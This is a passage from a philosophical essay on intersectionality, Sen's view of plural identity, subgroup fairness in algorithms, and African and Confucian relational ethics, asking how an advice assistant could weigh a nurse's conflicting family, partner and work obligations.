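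The Eighth Circuit did not fully accept his reasoning. After two new Supreme Court rulings, it upheld part of his decision on other grounds and sent the rest back. Crenshaw notes that in 1980 another appeals court accepted that the law protects Black women as a group.

Separate tests for race and sex can miss the harm. A simplified plant might hire white women for one department and Black men for another, and hire no Black women. Let b be 1 for a Black applicant and 0 for a white one, and let w be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. The plant then excludes an applicant exactly when b × w = 1. If we try to explain the exclusions as a sum, r × b + s × w, with a fixed amount r for race and s for sex, then r must be 0 because Black men are not excluded, and s must be 0 because white women are not excluded. The sum is then 0 for Black women too, although the plant excludes them. The real plant also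 restricted white women, but the same thing can happen wherever a rule or habit applies to a combination.

Other courts made the opposite mistake. In a case against Hughes Helicopters, judges decided that a Black woman could not represent all the company's women because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman. She had to prove her case from figures on Black women alone, and the company employed very few Black women. The court observed that promoting two more Black women would have brought the number of Black women supervisors up to the expected level, and it declined to infer discrimination. In a case against the drug company Travenol, two Black women tried to sue on behalf of all Black employees, but the court let them represent only Black women. It found extensive race discrimination at the plant and awarded back pay to the Black women but not to the Black men.

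Crenshaw admits that her complaints look inconsistent, since she objects both when courts treat Black women like everyone else and when they treat them as different. She answers that Black women's experience varies, and compares discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, which can hit someone from one direction or from several at once. A Black woman sometimes faces the same discrimination as white women, sometimes the same as Black men, sometimes both together, and sometimes discrimination that only Black women face. This claim is more moderate than the slogan that identities are inseparable. It implies that whether race and gender can be considered separately depends on the case and can't be assumed beforehand.

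Crenshaw's *Mapping the Margins* (1991) is about political movements. Madva and colleagues quote her remark that women of color often belong to two subordinated groups with conflicting agendas, and that white women and men of color seldom face the need to "split one's political energies" between them. For example, she asked the Los Angeles police for figures on domestic violence by district, and the department refused. Campaigners against domestic violence feared that the public would dismiss the violence as a minority problem, and people speaking for minority communities feared that the figures would make those communities look violent. Both fears were reasonable, but on this question neither group was speaking for the women who belonged to both and most needed the figures.

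### The objections to ranking

Madva and colleagues use this tradition against Sen, who as far as they can tell never engages with it. They first claim that people cannot always separate their memberships when they deliberate. They quote Beverly Smith, a Black feminist, who said of sorting a woman's life into parts about race, class and gender that "those separations just don't work." They also cite the philosopher Elizabeth Spelman's criticism of Simone de Beauvoir for comparing the situation of women with that of Black people. The comparison makes sense only if the women are white and the Black people are men.

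Madva and colleagues think one of Sen's examples repeats the error. Sen says that an Italian feminist who works for women's rights in Sudan acts "not primarily as an Italian, but as a feminist". They ask why acting as an Italian should exclude such work. An Italian may see Italy as closely connected to world politics, and a Sudanese Italian feminist may help Sudanese women by fighting racist policies in Italy.

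The criticism holds for the example, but it moves quickly from how people are treated to how they deliberate. An excluded applicant at the simplified plant cannot say how much of her exclusion is due to race and how much to sex, because there are no such amounts. When Ama deliberates, she mostly considers demands from particular people. Her aunt asks for money and her ward manager asks her to stay. She can tell these demands apart even if she could never say which part of her is Akan and which part is a nurse. The request that she come alone is harder to place, because it concerns both her lineage and her partnership.

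Madva and colleagues also object that the meaning of a membership is itself in dispute. Ranking memberships requires a list of options with settled meanings, which somebody must already have written. If being Italian and being a feminist count as rivals, someone has defined the Italian way of life as patriarchal, and Italy's own feminists would reject that definition. Sen's discussion of Islam has the same problem. He opposes both the militants who make confrontation part of the faith and politicians such as Tony Blair, who said that the true voice of Islam is moderate. He proposes instead a minimal core of belief that leaves each Muslim free to decide about tolerance. Madva and colleagues reply that this is one more definition, offered by a non-believer, and that many Muslims regard their stance on tolerance as part of their religion.

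This objection is a bigger problem for community-relative guidance than for Sen, who could let each person work out for herself what her memberships mean. An assistant that follows the norms of community c needs the set N(c) before it can answer, and if members disagree about what belongs in the set, somebody has to choose a version for them. In the table of Ama's options, her lineage rejects bringing her partner. A cousin might say that the family has always welcomed anyone who looks after one of its members, and that the aunts are confusing their church's norms with the lineage's. Letting a different membership govern the answer would not resolve that disagreement, because both sides are speaking for the lineage.

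Madva and colleagues also argue that once people have settled what a membership means, they often do not need to rank it against their others. For example, a Christian who believes that her faith requires her to accept gay people does not have to weigh her faith against her opposition to homophobia. Their larger example is the 2016 platform of the Movement for Black Lives, a coalition of Black organisations in the United States. The platform commits the coalition to raising up the most marginalised Black people, including those who are women, queer, Muslim or undocumented. Someone who understands Black politics this way does not need to ask whether race comes before gender.

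Reinterpreting identities can often remove a conflict between two ideas of who someone is, but practical conflicts can remain. If Ama understands being Akan as standing by the people she belongs to, including her partner, the two loyalties no longer compete in her own mind, but her aunts may still turn her partner away at the door. Deciding what it means to be Akan and what it means to be a nurse also doesn't settle whether she should miss a shift on a short-staffed ward, since she can't be in Leeds and Kumasi on the same day.

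Their last objection is that requiring people to rank their memberships can be unjust even where ranking is possible, because the people who must choose did not set the terms of the choice. The women at General Motors could complain about race or about sex, and either choice meant denying what was distinctive about their treatment. Madva and colleagues quote the writer Cherríe Moraga, who says "I refuse the split" about her white and brown, English- and Spanish-speaking roots.

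Sen's claim that people are free to set their priorities survives this objection. His claim that they have a duty to do so is harder to defend, since it would oblige Moraga to rank things she has good reason not to rank. A designer could impose the same duty without noticing, by building an assistant that begins every conversation by asking which community to follow. All its users would then have to rank their communities, and those whose communities conflict most would lose the most by answering. But Ama will do one of the four things in her table, even if she refuses to rank anything. The injustice in her case, if there is one, comes from relatives who made it impossible for her to have both the money and the partner, and an adviser can say so.

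### Evidence from 89 women

Madva and colleagues prefer integration, in which people work their memberships into a whole instead of ranking them, and they cite one study in direct support. In *Use of an Intersectional Framework to Understand Black Women's Racial and Gender Identities*, Settles (2006) studied 89 Black women. She measured how important being a woman, being a Black person and being a Black woman were to them, and analysed their accounts of the rewards and difficulties. Being a Black woman was more important to them than either of the other two identities. According to Madva and colleagues, women who attached more importance to being Black also attached more to being women.

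The first result supports Crenshaw, since the combination mattered to these women in its own right. The second is weaker evidence against Sen than it looks. He is concerned with what a person does when two memberships conflict, and a woman can rate both as very important and still have to put one first. The ratings may also rise together partly because some people attach importance to all their groups and others to none.

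Another result from Settles fits Sen better. She measured interference, roughly the degree to which the pressures of one identity get in the way of another. Interference in the women's Black identity was associated with lower self-esteem and more depression, while interference in their identity as women was not. So the women could answer questions about the two identities separately, and their answers were related differently to their wellbeing. The study is small and shows only associations, but if it supports any general view, it is that people experience their identities as a whole and can also distinguish the parts.

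Some people who belong to several subordinated groups do rank them, and have thought hard about it. Madva and colleagues quote Lorelai DeCora Means, a founder of Women of All Red Nations, an organisation of Native American women: "We are American Indian women, in that order." She held that Native Americans' survival depended on ending colonial rule, and that nothing else was on the agenda until then. Madva and colleagues respond by citing writers who argue that colonisers destroyed fairly equal relations between men and women in many tribes, so decolonisation properly understood already includes the fight against patriarchy. That may be the better history, but while it shows that Means had an alternative, it gives no reason to think that she was confused or that outsiders had imposed the ranking on her. A theory that puts marginalised women's own accounts first therefore has to allow for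 her account.

### British and Muslim

The obvious way to defend Sen is to count combinations of identities as options. He mentions choosing among "combinations of identities" in one passage, the only one Madva and colleagues found. On this approach, the British Muslims in Qizilbash's example, who looked for ways to be both British and Muslim, chose an option that other people had left out.

Madva and colleagues give several answers. One is that a longer list can be as coercive as a short one if people must still choose between being British, being Muslim and being British Muslim. Another is that the options may not make sense as alternatives. If a woman has found a way to be both British and Muslim, her understanding of being Muslim already includes being British, and it is hard to say what she would do differently if she put "British Muslim" above "Muslim".

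Madva and colleagues doubt that "choice" is the right word because of how people arrive at such an understanding. A British Muslim who studies the Quran to find out what it requires of a citizen is trying to get the answer right, as a historian would. Feminist Muslims who reinterpret the holy texts present their readings as correct, and would be insulted to hear that they had picked the interpretation they liked. Other people try out a way of living and learn from experience whether it suits them. Madva and colleagues accept that a defender of Sen could describe all this as choosing at a higher level, but they think the description explains nothing.

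I think they are right about the word, and the distinction matters in practice. Someone who believes she has discovered what her faith requires will expect an adviser to engage with her reasons, not to treat her view as a choice she could simply make again. Telling her that she has "selected" a liberal Islam would misdescribe her and give an argument to relatives who accuse her of making it up.

Much of Sen's view survives these criticisms. Madva and colleagues share his objection to singular identity. His claim that no one else may fix a person's priorities for her also stands, since the critics complain that lists of options let other people do exactly that. They also agree that individuals have to choose which social and political projects to pursue, and that people sometimes juggle memberships or switch between them. But the picture of a person weighing a set of finished identities does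 not survive. Ama does have to choose, but between particular claims on her money and time, and some of those claims come from several of her memberships at once.

### Four ways of holding memberships together

Sen and his critics both write as if there were one correct account of how people relate to their groups. The psychologists Sonia Roccas and Marilynn Brewer (2002), in *Social Identity Complexity*, suggest that people differ. They ask whom a person with several memberships counts as "us", and they describe four patterns. Applied to Ama, with only her lineage and her profession in view, the patterns look like this:

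- **Intersection.** "Us" means people who share all her memberships, so she identifies with other Akan nurses. Akan people who are not nurses, and nurses who are not Akan, are outsiders to some degree.
- **Dominance.** One membership defines "us" and the others are details. She is Akan, and nursing is what she happens to do for a living.
- **Compartmentalization.** "Us" depends on the setting. On the ward she is a nurse, and on the phone to Kumasi she is a niece.
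- **Merger.** "Us" includes anyone who shares any of her memberships, so she identifies with all Akan people and all nurses.

In Roccas and Brewer's scheme, Sen's woman who is French at the consulate and vegetarian at dinner compartmentalizes her identities, while Means's position is close to dominance. The women in Settles's study attached most importance to the combination of their identities, which looks like intersection, but intersectional writers are mostly closer to merger. Intersection gives the narrowest "us" of the four types, whereas the Movement for Black Lives wants its members to regard the concerns of many groups as their own.

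Each pattern would lead Ama to expect something different from an assistant. If her lineage is dominant, being asked to rank her communities will seem odd or disloyal to her. If she compartmentalizes, she has probably never needed a ranking, and the funeral is a shock because it brings two of her communities into the same week. If she merges, she feels every claim at full strength, and being told to prioritize will not relieve her much. Applying these patterns to obligations goes further than Roccas and Brewer do, since they describe whom people identify with, and someone may owe something to a group they don't identify with.

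Sen hopes that people who see their own plurality will be less hostile to others. In *Social Identity Complexity and Outgroup Tolerance* (2005), Marilynn Brewer and Kathleen Pierce interviewed adults in Ohio and found that those who saw less overlap between the memberships of their various groups were more favourable to affirmative action and multiculturalism. This fits Sen's hope better than anything he cites, but it is a correlation. Tolerant people may mix more widely and so notice how little their groups overlap.

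### A set of norms for every combination

If memberships combine into something new, a designer might give each combination its own set of norms. The assistant would then look up the norms of Akan nurses instead of consulting those of Akan people and nurses separately. In the notation used earlier, a single set N(Akan and nurse) would replace N(Akan) and N(nurse), and might contain actions found in neither. This would directly answer Crenshaw's complaint about the trial judge.

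The number of possible combinations doubles with each membership that a person can either have or lack, so n memberships give 2ⁿ combinations, and ten give 1,024. An ordinary opinion poll of 1,000 people would then average about one person per combination. Even if every combination were equally common, about 385 would have nobody by chance, because the probability that all 1,000 people miss a given combination is (1 − 1/1,024)¹⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 0.38. Real memberships are not equally common, so a few combinations would have dozens of people and far more would be empty.

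A community's norms cannot be learned from one person. To estimate what share of a group accepts an action to within ten percentage points, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, a pollster needs about 96 people. Polling every one of the 1,024 combinations of ten memberships would therefore take over 98,000 respondents, again assuming they are spread evenly across the combinations. Twenty memberships give 1,048,576 combinations and would need about 100 million respondents.

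Statisticians can improve estimates for small groups by using data from other groups. *A Multilevel Approach to Modeling Health Inequalities at the Intersection of Multiple Social Identities* (Evans et al., 2018) uses this method. The model predicts the outcome for each combination of identities from its separate parts, then adds a correction for the combination itself, which it shrinks towards zero when there is little data. The estimate for a rare combination is therefore close to the sum of its parts. This is statistically reasonable, but it means that the people about whom least is known get roughly the additive treatment that intersectionality was meant to replace.

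Most combinations of memberships are not communities, and this is a deeper problem that more data would not solve. Norms exist where people expect things of each other and react when someone falls short. If three Akan lesbian nurses in Leeds have never met, the average of their opinions about funerals is only a statistic, and none of them has any reason to defer to it. If Ama is the only one, the norms of her combination are whatever she already thinks, and the assistant can only repeat her own view to her as if it carried a community's authority.

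Combinations of identities sometimes become communities. The Combahee River Collective, a group of Black lesbian feminists in Boston, published a joint statement of their politics in 1977. Its members met, argued and worked out shared expectations over several years. Groups that a designer creates by combining categories in a database have not gone through this process.

### Where to stop dividing

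The trial judge in the General Motors case worried that if Black women counted as a protected class, there could be new classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". The difficulty was real, though his conclusion was poor. In *Judge v. Marsh* (1986), a federal court in Washington accepted claims based on a combination but limited them to two characteristics, for fear of turning discrimination law into a "many-headed Hydra". The British Parliament set the same limit in the Equality Act 2010's rule on combined discrimination, but the government announced the next year that it would not bring the rule into force. Both limits rest on little more than convenience, since a disabled Black woman can face treatment that depends on all three characteristics.

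Researchers who check algorithms for unfair treatment face the same problem in mathematical form. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a system that accepts Black men and white women and rejects everybody else. If the four groups are of equal size, it accepts half of all men, half of all women, half of all Black people and half of all white people, so it passes every test on a single characteristic even though it rejects every Black woman. They explain that nobody can demand fairness for every possible subgroup, because any system that makes mistakes is unfair to the subgroup of people it got wrong. They instead protect a large collection of subgroups that fairly simple rules can define, and count a disparity for less when the subgroup is smaller. This makes the calculation manageable but gives less protection to people in rare combinations.

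Himmelreich, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, treat the difficulty as both statistical and moral. Combined groups tend to be small, so it is hard to verify that a system treats them fairly, and deciding how much certainty to demand is partly a moral question. The paper sketches a solution based on ordinary hypothesis testing, which at least makes that decision explicit. With few observations, though, a test will often miss a real disparity. If the group must prove the disparity, its members are then in the same position as the woman who sued Hughes Helicopters.

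The philosopher Youjin Kong (2022) argues in *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* that developers either keep splitting groups without end or stop at an arbitrary point. She thinks they face this dilemma because they intersect attributes, when intersectionality was originally about how oppressions such as racism and sexism work together. On her view, a combination deserves attention when there is a real pattern of injustice behind it. That gives a principled reason to single out Black women at a car plant but not left-handed accountants, though people will disagree about which patterns are real.

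Crenshaw notes in a footnote that white men who sue for reverse discrimination are also complaining as a combination of race and sex. A claim based on either one alone would fail, since the employer did not disadvantage white women or Black men. Yet she found no case in which a court refused to hear white men on that ground. Courts saw Black women as a subdivision and white men as the ordinary case. Similarly, when an assistant has no special entry for a user's community, its general advice may reflect the expectations of a particular combination of people, which nobody has to defend because it is never named.

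Gasdaglis and Madva, two of Sen's critics, have proposed that there is no correct stopping point. *Intersectionality as a Regulative Ideal* (2020) treats intersectionality as a standing instruction to inquirers to keep asking whether their categories hide a difference that matters. An adviser talking to one person can follow that instruction. She can ask Ama whether being the eldest niece or living abroad makes a difference, and drop whatever turns out to be irrelevant to the funeral. A designer who builds a table of community norms cannot do this, because the columns have to be fixed before the user arrives. A table with few columns will leave out the combinations that Crenshaw wrote about, and one with many will have rows that contain one person or nobody. The designer has to settle on a number in between, and that choice determines which communities a user can have.

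## Do relational traditions say which obligation comes first?

A designer who cannot write norms for every combination of memberships might look for a rule that ranks them. Relational ethics is a natural place to look, because people who ground obligations in relationships have to consider what happens when two relationships conflict. African and Confucian philosophers have argued about such cases in detail, and they rank some obligations quite firmly. It is less clear whether they rank the two that conflict for Ama, whose Akan lineage wants her to attend her uncle's funeral without the woman she lives with.

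### Menkiti and Gyekye

The best-known dispute in African communitarian philosophy is about how far a community makes its members who they are. The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti took a strong position in *Person and Community in African Traditional Thought* (1984), holding that the community's reality comes before that of any individual life, and that being a person is something a human being can fail to achieve. The philosopher Tosin Adeate explains that, on Menkiti's account, an individual enters the community through upbringing and ritual, then sustains her personhood by meeting the obligations of her "stations" in it. Menkiti concludes that duties to the collective come first and individual rights second.

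In *Person and community in African thought* (2002, first published in 1992), the Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye replies that the community only partly makes the person. He agrees that nobody chooses whether to live among other people, and cites an Akan saying that a person is not a palm tree, complete in itself. But he thinks people are also by nature rational, capable of virtue and able to choose. The community nurtures these capacities but does not create them, so a member can step back from its values and amend or reject them.

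Gyekye also disputes Menkiti's evidence that small children are not yet persons. Menkiti relied partly on the fact that English speakers call a baby "it", but Gyekye points out that Akan uses one pronoun for a baby, an old man and a dog. Menkiti also contrasted the elaborate funerals of old people with the muted mourning for a child. Gyekye replies that the scale of an Akan funeral depends on what the dead person achieved and contributed, and that some old people get a simple one. If he is right, the large share that Ama's family wants from her is partly a public judgment of her uncle, and relatives can argue about how large it should be.

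On what comes first, though, Gyekye is closer to Menkiti. He lists rights to equal treatment, property, free speech and association, and says that people have duties to themselves as well as to others. But he ranks duties above rights, and thinks it may occasionally be right to override a person's rights to protect the community's good. In his 1997 book *Tradition and Modernity* he gives individual and community "equal moral standing", a phrase that J. O. Famakinwa examines in *How Moderate is Kwame Gyekye's Moderate Communitarianism?* (2010). Other critics doubt that he improved on Menkiti. Bernard Matolino's *Radicals versus Moderates* (2009) disputes his criticism of Menkiti and his claim to take rights more seriously. Richard Ansah and Modestha Mensah argue that, when interests conflict, Gyekye ends up putting the community first, as the radicals do.

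This dispute settles less than it seems to for someone with several communities, because both sides compare one person with one community. If the community comes before the person, Ama's lineage and her profession both outrank her own wishes, but it doesn't follow that either outranks the other. Menkiti writes of "stations" in the plural but doesn't rank them. Gyekye defines a community as people with common interests, goals and values who see themselves "primarily" as members of the group. Under that definition, Ama could hardly belong to two communities at once.

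The priority of duties over rights is also easy to misapply. Ama's aunts may describe her partnership as a private wish, so that duty to the lineage comes first. But if living with someone for years creates obligations, Ama has a duty on each side, and the ranking does not help her choose. Gyekye's account does give her standing, as an Akan woman, to question the request that she come alone, since he holds that communities change because their members reassess what they have inherited.

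### Metz on harmony

In *A Relational Moral Theory* (2022), Thaddeus Metz avoids some of this difficulty by denying that the group comes first. In his theory, communal relationship is what matters morally, and it is a way individuals can and should treat one another. He uses African philosophy to build a theory for people anywhere, and says he is not describing the beliefs of any particular African people.

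In *African Moral Theory and Public Governance* (2009), Metz counts an act as right so far as it prizes harmony with others. Harmony consists of identity and solidarity. People identify with each other when they see themselves and each other as part of a "we" and work together on common projects. They show solidarity when they care about each other's welfare and help each other for the other's sake. Workers and managers in many firms identify with each other but show little solidarity, while an anonymous donor shows solidarity without identifying with the recipients. A dictator and subjects too frightened to rebel have neither, however peaceful the country is. Metz says that English speakers call the combination of identity and solidarity friendship, or love in a broad sense.

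Metz's main example is whether an official in a recently independent African state may favour his relatives when awarding government jobs and contracts. The common saying "charity begins at home" and an ethic that values close relationships might both seem to support him. Metz agrees that closeness counts, since someone who can rescue only one of two people should save her own child before a stranger. The official therefore seems to have a duty to his family and another to the public.

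Metz concludes that the official's duty to the public prevails, because friendly relationships should not be promoted "by unfriendly means". By the same principle, it would be wrong to kidnap a stranger and cut out his liver to save a dying relative. The official's favouritism is less violent but still unfriendly. A state that routinely favours its officials' relatives taxes the majority to benefit a few, and people stop thinking of it as theirs. Even if only one official favours his relatives, he exploits the colleagues who turned their own away.

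Metz would have an official use a lottery to choose between two equally good candidates when one is his friend, though picking the friend might seem harmless. Officials who may favour friends in a tie will start to overrate them, and the public will suspect this even when it isn't happening. Keeping the practice secret would be worse, since people cannot share a life on terms that one side hides.

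He does allow the state to favour people with certain ties to it. It may give some preference to veterans, out of gratitude, and to people it has wronged, as South Africa wronged its black citizens under apartheid. He also holds that a person who can either make amends to a friend they have wronged or make two new friends should make amends first, if that is feasible.

The rescue and the liver case are both extreme, and most choices fall between them. In the rescue, the child and the stranger are in the same danger and differ only in their tie to the rescuer. In the liver case, the relative's need is desperate and still doesn't justify the means. We can't tell from either case how much need outweighs how many years of closeness, as when a cousin wants a modest favour and a stranger is in serious trouble. Metz's book holds that everyone matters and that a person must do more for those related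 to her in certain ways, but it doesn't specify how much one consideration counts against the other. When he defends preferential hiring, he says that making amends implies no specific ratio of benefits to burdens.

In *Relational Ethics and Partiality* (2017), Motsamai Molefe doubts that relationships alone can explain special concern. He argues that a person should help a friend for the friend's sake, not for the friendship's, and that a theory based only on the relationship gets this wrong. He also thinks such a theory leaves out reasons that come from the agent's own life. Ama, for example, may care about her work because it is hers, and not only because of her ties to colleagues and patients. Metz's rule that help must be for the other person's sake partly answers the first objection, but not the second.

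The rule about means helps Ama more than any ranking of closeness. If she gave a cousin a hospital bed out of turn, she would be doing what Metz's official does. If she missed her shift without arranging leave, she would be taking advantage of nurses who came in when their own relatives died. The family's request also looks worse under this rule. Her relatives are asking her to keep the peace with them by shutting out her partner, which is an unfriendly means unless the partner is truly content to stay at home. But bringing her partner to the burial after the family asked her not to isn't obviously friendly either.

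Closeness does not clearly settle which obligation comes first. Ama has belonged to her lineage since birth but rarely sees her relatives, while she has known her partner for less time but shares a household with her. *Cross-cultural and Applied Ethics in the Light of a Relational Moral Theory* (Metz 2025), a reply to six critics, still presents the theory as a comprehensive principle of rightness. Such a principle needs a way to compare the length of a relationship with its intensity, or else has to leave the comparison to judgment.

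### The stolen sheep

Confucian writers rank obligations more openly. In the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius (551–479 BCE), a governor praises an upright man in his district who testified that his own father had taken a sheep. Confucius answers, in passage 13.18, that among upright people where he comes from, fathers cover for their sons and sons cover for their fathers, and that he finds uprightness in this.

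In this narrow case, the father has taken one sheep, and the son has to decide whether to speak against him. Confucius doesn't say that the father may keep the sheep. The verb for "cover", *yin*, can mean hiding something or merely not disclosing it, and the scholar Liao Mingchun has proposed that it instead means father and son correct each other. On the usual reading, a son's tie to his father outranks his duty to help the authorities punish a small crime.

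Confucians also recognise a duty to remonstrate, which means urging a parent or superior who is wrong to change course. In *Analects* 4.18 Confucius tells children to do this gently and to stay respectful if their parents will not listen. He is blunter in the *Classic of Filial Piety*, a later text that presents him in conversation with a disciple. Asked whether a son who obeys all his father's orders is filial, he indignantly replies that a son must object when his father is about to do wrong. Xunzi, a Confucian of the third century BCE, held that one should follow what is right rather than one's father when the two conflict.

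The *Book of Rites*, an early collection on ritual and conduct, allows failed objections to end a minister's obligation to his ruler but not a son's obligation to his parents. A minister who has objected three times without effect should leave his ruler, while a son who has done the same should follow his parents, weeping.

If we treat Ama's senior relatives as parents and her employer as a ruler, she could leave her job at the hospital but not her lineage. Before obeying or refusing her family, she should tell them that they are wrong to exclude her partner. If they won't listen, the *Book of Rites* points towards going without her partner, in tears, while Xunzi points towards refusing, provided the exclusion is wrong. These steps are useful to her because she can start on them before anyone has ranked her communities.

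### The emperor's father

Mencius (fourth century BCE), the most influential Confucian after Confucius, discussed a harder case. In passage 7A35 of the *Mencius*, a student asks what would have happened if the father of the legendary emperor Shun had killed a man. Mencius says that the minister of justice would simply have arrested the father. The student asks whether Shun would have forbidden it, and Mencius says that Shun would have had no basis for doing so. Instead, he says, Shun would have thrown away the empire like an old shoe, carried his father off in secret to live by the sea, and been happy there for the rest of his life.

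Mencius gives two orderings in this exchange. While Shun is emperor, he may not use his office to protect his father, which is also Metz's view of the official. But if Shun has to choose between being emperor and being a son, he stays a son. This solution works only if he can leave one of the roles, and it ignores the dead man's family, who get no justice.

Around 100 BCE, the historian Sima Qian told a story in which neither role can be left so easily. Shi She, chief minister of the state of Chu, chased a murderer and found it was his own father. He let him go, had himself tied up and reported what he had done. The king offered to treat the matter as a failed pursuit. Shi She replied that a son who does not favour his father is not filial, and a minister who does not uphold his ruler's law is not loyal. He then killed himself. He put his father first when he had to act, but he did not think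 this cancelled his duty to the law.

Modern interpreters disagree about whether the family always comes first. Liu Qingping argued in 2007 that Shun's conduct is corruption, both in this case and when he gives his wicked brother land to govern. In Liu's view, Confucians make affection between blood relatives supreme and so undermine the general benevolence they also teach. Guo Qiyong replied that concern for other people grows out of love of family, and that Confucius was protecting a private sphere from officials. He added that many legal systems excuse close relatives from testifying. In 2017, Huang Yong explained the son's silence by the duty to remonstrate. A father will not listen to a son who has denounced him, but a son who has kept quiet may be able to persuade him to return the sheep.

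Huang's reading explains the sheep story well and fits the passages about objecting, although Confucius does not mention persuasion in 13.18. It works less well for Shun, because persuading a killer cannot bring back the victim. Liu's criticism is therefore strongest against Mencius's case, and a reader could reasonably accept the priority of family in the sheep story and reject it in Shun's. A designer who wanted to give an assistant "the Confucian ranking" would have to take a side in this argument.

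### Closer before more distant

Confucians agree more widely that people owe most to those closest to them and less to those more distant. Mencius defended this view against the Mohists, a rival school that taught impartial care. The Mohist Yi Zhi held that people should love everyone equally, though they start practising this love with their parents. Mencius asked whether Yi Zhi really thought that a man loves his neighbour's baby as he loves his brother's child.

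Ritual writers expressed closeness by length of mourning. In the *Ceremonies and Rites*, a classic of early ritual, a son mourns his father into the third year. He mourns his father's brother for a year, a first cousin on his father's side for nine months, and his mother's brother for three months. An assistant could easily look up a ranking like this.

It would give a strange result for Ama, however. The *Ceremonies and Rites* describe a society that traced descent through fathers, while the Akan trace lineage through mothers, and an Akan man's traditional heirs include his sister's children. If Ama's dead uncle is her mother's brother, he is one of her most important relatives by Akan reckoning but near the bottom of the list by the Chinese one. The rule "closer before more distant" works only once someone has decided how to measure distance, and communities measure it differently, which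 seriously limits the rule's use for choosing between them.

The Confucian text *Six Virtues* seems to rank lineage above spouse directly. Archaeologists found it in 1993, written on bamboo strips in a tomb at Guodian in central China that dates from around 300 BCE. According to one passage, a man breaks off with his ruler for the sake of his father, but not with his father for the sake of his ruler. He likewise puts his brothers above his wife and his kinsmen above his friends. Some scholars think the passage applies only to mourning, and settles which death takes precedence when two coincide. Others read it as a general order of obligations. On the broader reading, Ama should side with her lineage, at least if a partner counts as a wife.

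Mencius points the other way. Shun married without telling his parents because they would have stopped him (5A2). Mencius defends him by saying that a man and a woman living together is the greatest of human relationships, and that giving it up would only have made Shun resent his parents. He adds that the worst way to fail one's parents is to have no descendants (4A26). The marriage therefore overrides the parents' authority, but partly for their benefit, which makes it an awkward precedent for Ama. Her relatives could say that it concerns a man and a woman and their children. Contemporary Confucians also disagree about same-sex marriage, and Bai Tongdong has argued that a Confucian can support it.

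### Equal ties and unrecognised ties

Rankings by closeness and role settle many questions. Under these rankings, Ama should put her mother before an acquaintance, and should not use her position on the ward for her cousins' benefit. The rankings don't settle cases where two ties are equally close and each party needs something that harms the other.

Liu Xiang's *Biographies of Exemplary Women*, from the first century BCE, tells of a woman whose obligations to her father and her husband conflict. A man who wants to murder her husband seizes her father and makes him ask her for help. If she refuses, her father will die, and if she agrees, her husband will. She tells the killer to strike the person with freshly washed hair sleeping in a certain room. Then she sends her husband to sleep elsewhere, washes her own hair and lies down in his place. The killer finds that he has beheaded the wife,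 and is so moved that he spares the husband.

Liu Xiang admired her, but she did not find out which tie came first. She honoured both by taking all the harm on herself, which no decent adviser would recommend as a general method. People caught between family and partner often do a milder version of this. They pay for both, work extra shifts to make up for the absence, and tell nobody how tired they are. An assistant that looked only for an option acceptable to every community might steer Ama towards this, because her exhaustion breaks no community's rule.

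A different difficulty arises when someone refuses to recognise a tie. Suppose Ama's relatives do not accept that she and the woman she lives with are a couple. On Menkiti's account, obligations come with the stations that a community defines. The lineage may have no station for Ama's partner, and then what Ama owes her would not count. Nompumelelo Zinhle Manzini (2018) argues in *Menkiti's normative communitarian conception of personhood as gendered, ableist and anti-queer* that his account marginalises at least one of three groups (people it disadvantages by gender, disabled people and queer people), and that philosophers should reject it for this reason. A weaker form of the criticism applies to Gyekye, who says that marrying and raising children affect a person's social status in African communities but never her personhood. On his view, Ama would remain a full person but could still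 lose her relatives' respect.

Metz's theory does better here. Ama and her partner think of themselves as "we", run a household together and look after each other, so they have the kind of relationship he values, whether or not her aunts acknowledge it. He notes that many Africans believe in some obligation to marry and have children, and he presents his principle as reflecting such beliefs, but his definition of harmony does not mention the sex of the people in it.

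Kwasi Wiredu, another Ghanaian philosopher, offers a further way to order obligations by distinguishing morality from custom. He holds that morality in the strict sense requires impartial concern for other people's interests and applies everywhere, while customs vary and bind less deeply. Helping the widow would then be a moral matter, and who may stand next to whom at a funeral would be a customary one. Ama's aunts might reply that a funeral involves both morality and custom, but they would have to explain whose interests her partner's absence protects.

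It may also be the lineage that rejects Ama, in which case the two relational traditions lead to opposite advice. Shun's father set fire to a granary with his son on the roof and later filled in a well his son was digging, yet Mencius praises Shun for serving his parents devotedly. A Confucian who follows this example will think that a relative's rejection does not end the obligation. For Metz, sharing a life requires others to include you in return. If Ama's relatives cut her off, there is less of a relationship left for her to honour, although she may have reason to try to repair it.

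### Judgment and elders

Defenders of both traditions can say that nobody should have expected a formula. Mencius uses the term *quan*, originally the weight on a scale, for weighing up a particular situation. In 4A17 an opponent asks whether a man should pull his drowning sister-in-law out by the hand, since propriety forbids men and women to touch. Mencius says that only a wolf would let her drown, and that reaching out to her is *quan*. In 7A26 he criticises people who hold to the middle position without weighing, because they fix on one thing and neglect a hundred others. Confucius treats the skill as a late achievement, saying in *Analects* 9.30 that some people are ready to join others in taking a firm stand but not yet in weighing things.

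In Africa, people often turn to elders and discussion to settle such questions. Wiredu describes how elders in traditional Ashanti government talked until they reached consensus on something everyone was willing to do, even if their opinions still differed. He calls this "agreed actions without necessarily agreed notions". The Congolese theologian Bénézet Bujo gives a similar role to the palaver, a meeting at which a family or village works out together what someone should do. Metz notes that many Africans prefer consensus to majority rule, partly because a minority that keeps losing votes becomes alienated.

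These replies are reasonable, since a parent or judge with no formula can still decide well. But if the right answer comes from practised judgment or from a meeting, an assistant cannot find it in a list of the community's norms.

An AI system might supply some of the judgment. A language model given the details can help Ama notice what matters, such as that her partner has not been asked what she wants, or that the cousins are bringing their husbands. It may have more information about mourning rules than any elder. But it has only Ama's account, and cannot see her aunt's face when someone mentions the partner. People also develop the Confucian skill through years of being somebody's child, colleague and friend, and of suffering the results of their mistakes. Whether a system without that history can match the skill is an empirical question that a plausible answer in one conversation doesn't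 settle.

It is much harder for an assistant to replace the elders. An Akan elder knows what Ama's uncle did for her and what other relatives have paid, and will sit with the same people at the next funeral. Elders can also accept a smaller sum on the lineage's behalf or tell the aunts to make room for the partner, which no adviser can do. Amugongo and colleagues describe trust as a relation that people live out with each other, not a property that a system can have. They say developers who want trust should record whom they consulted and how those people's values went into the system. These records would make the assistant's advice easier to check, but would not give the assistant an elder's authority to settle what Ama pays.

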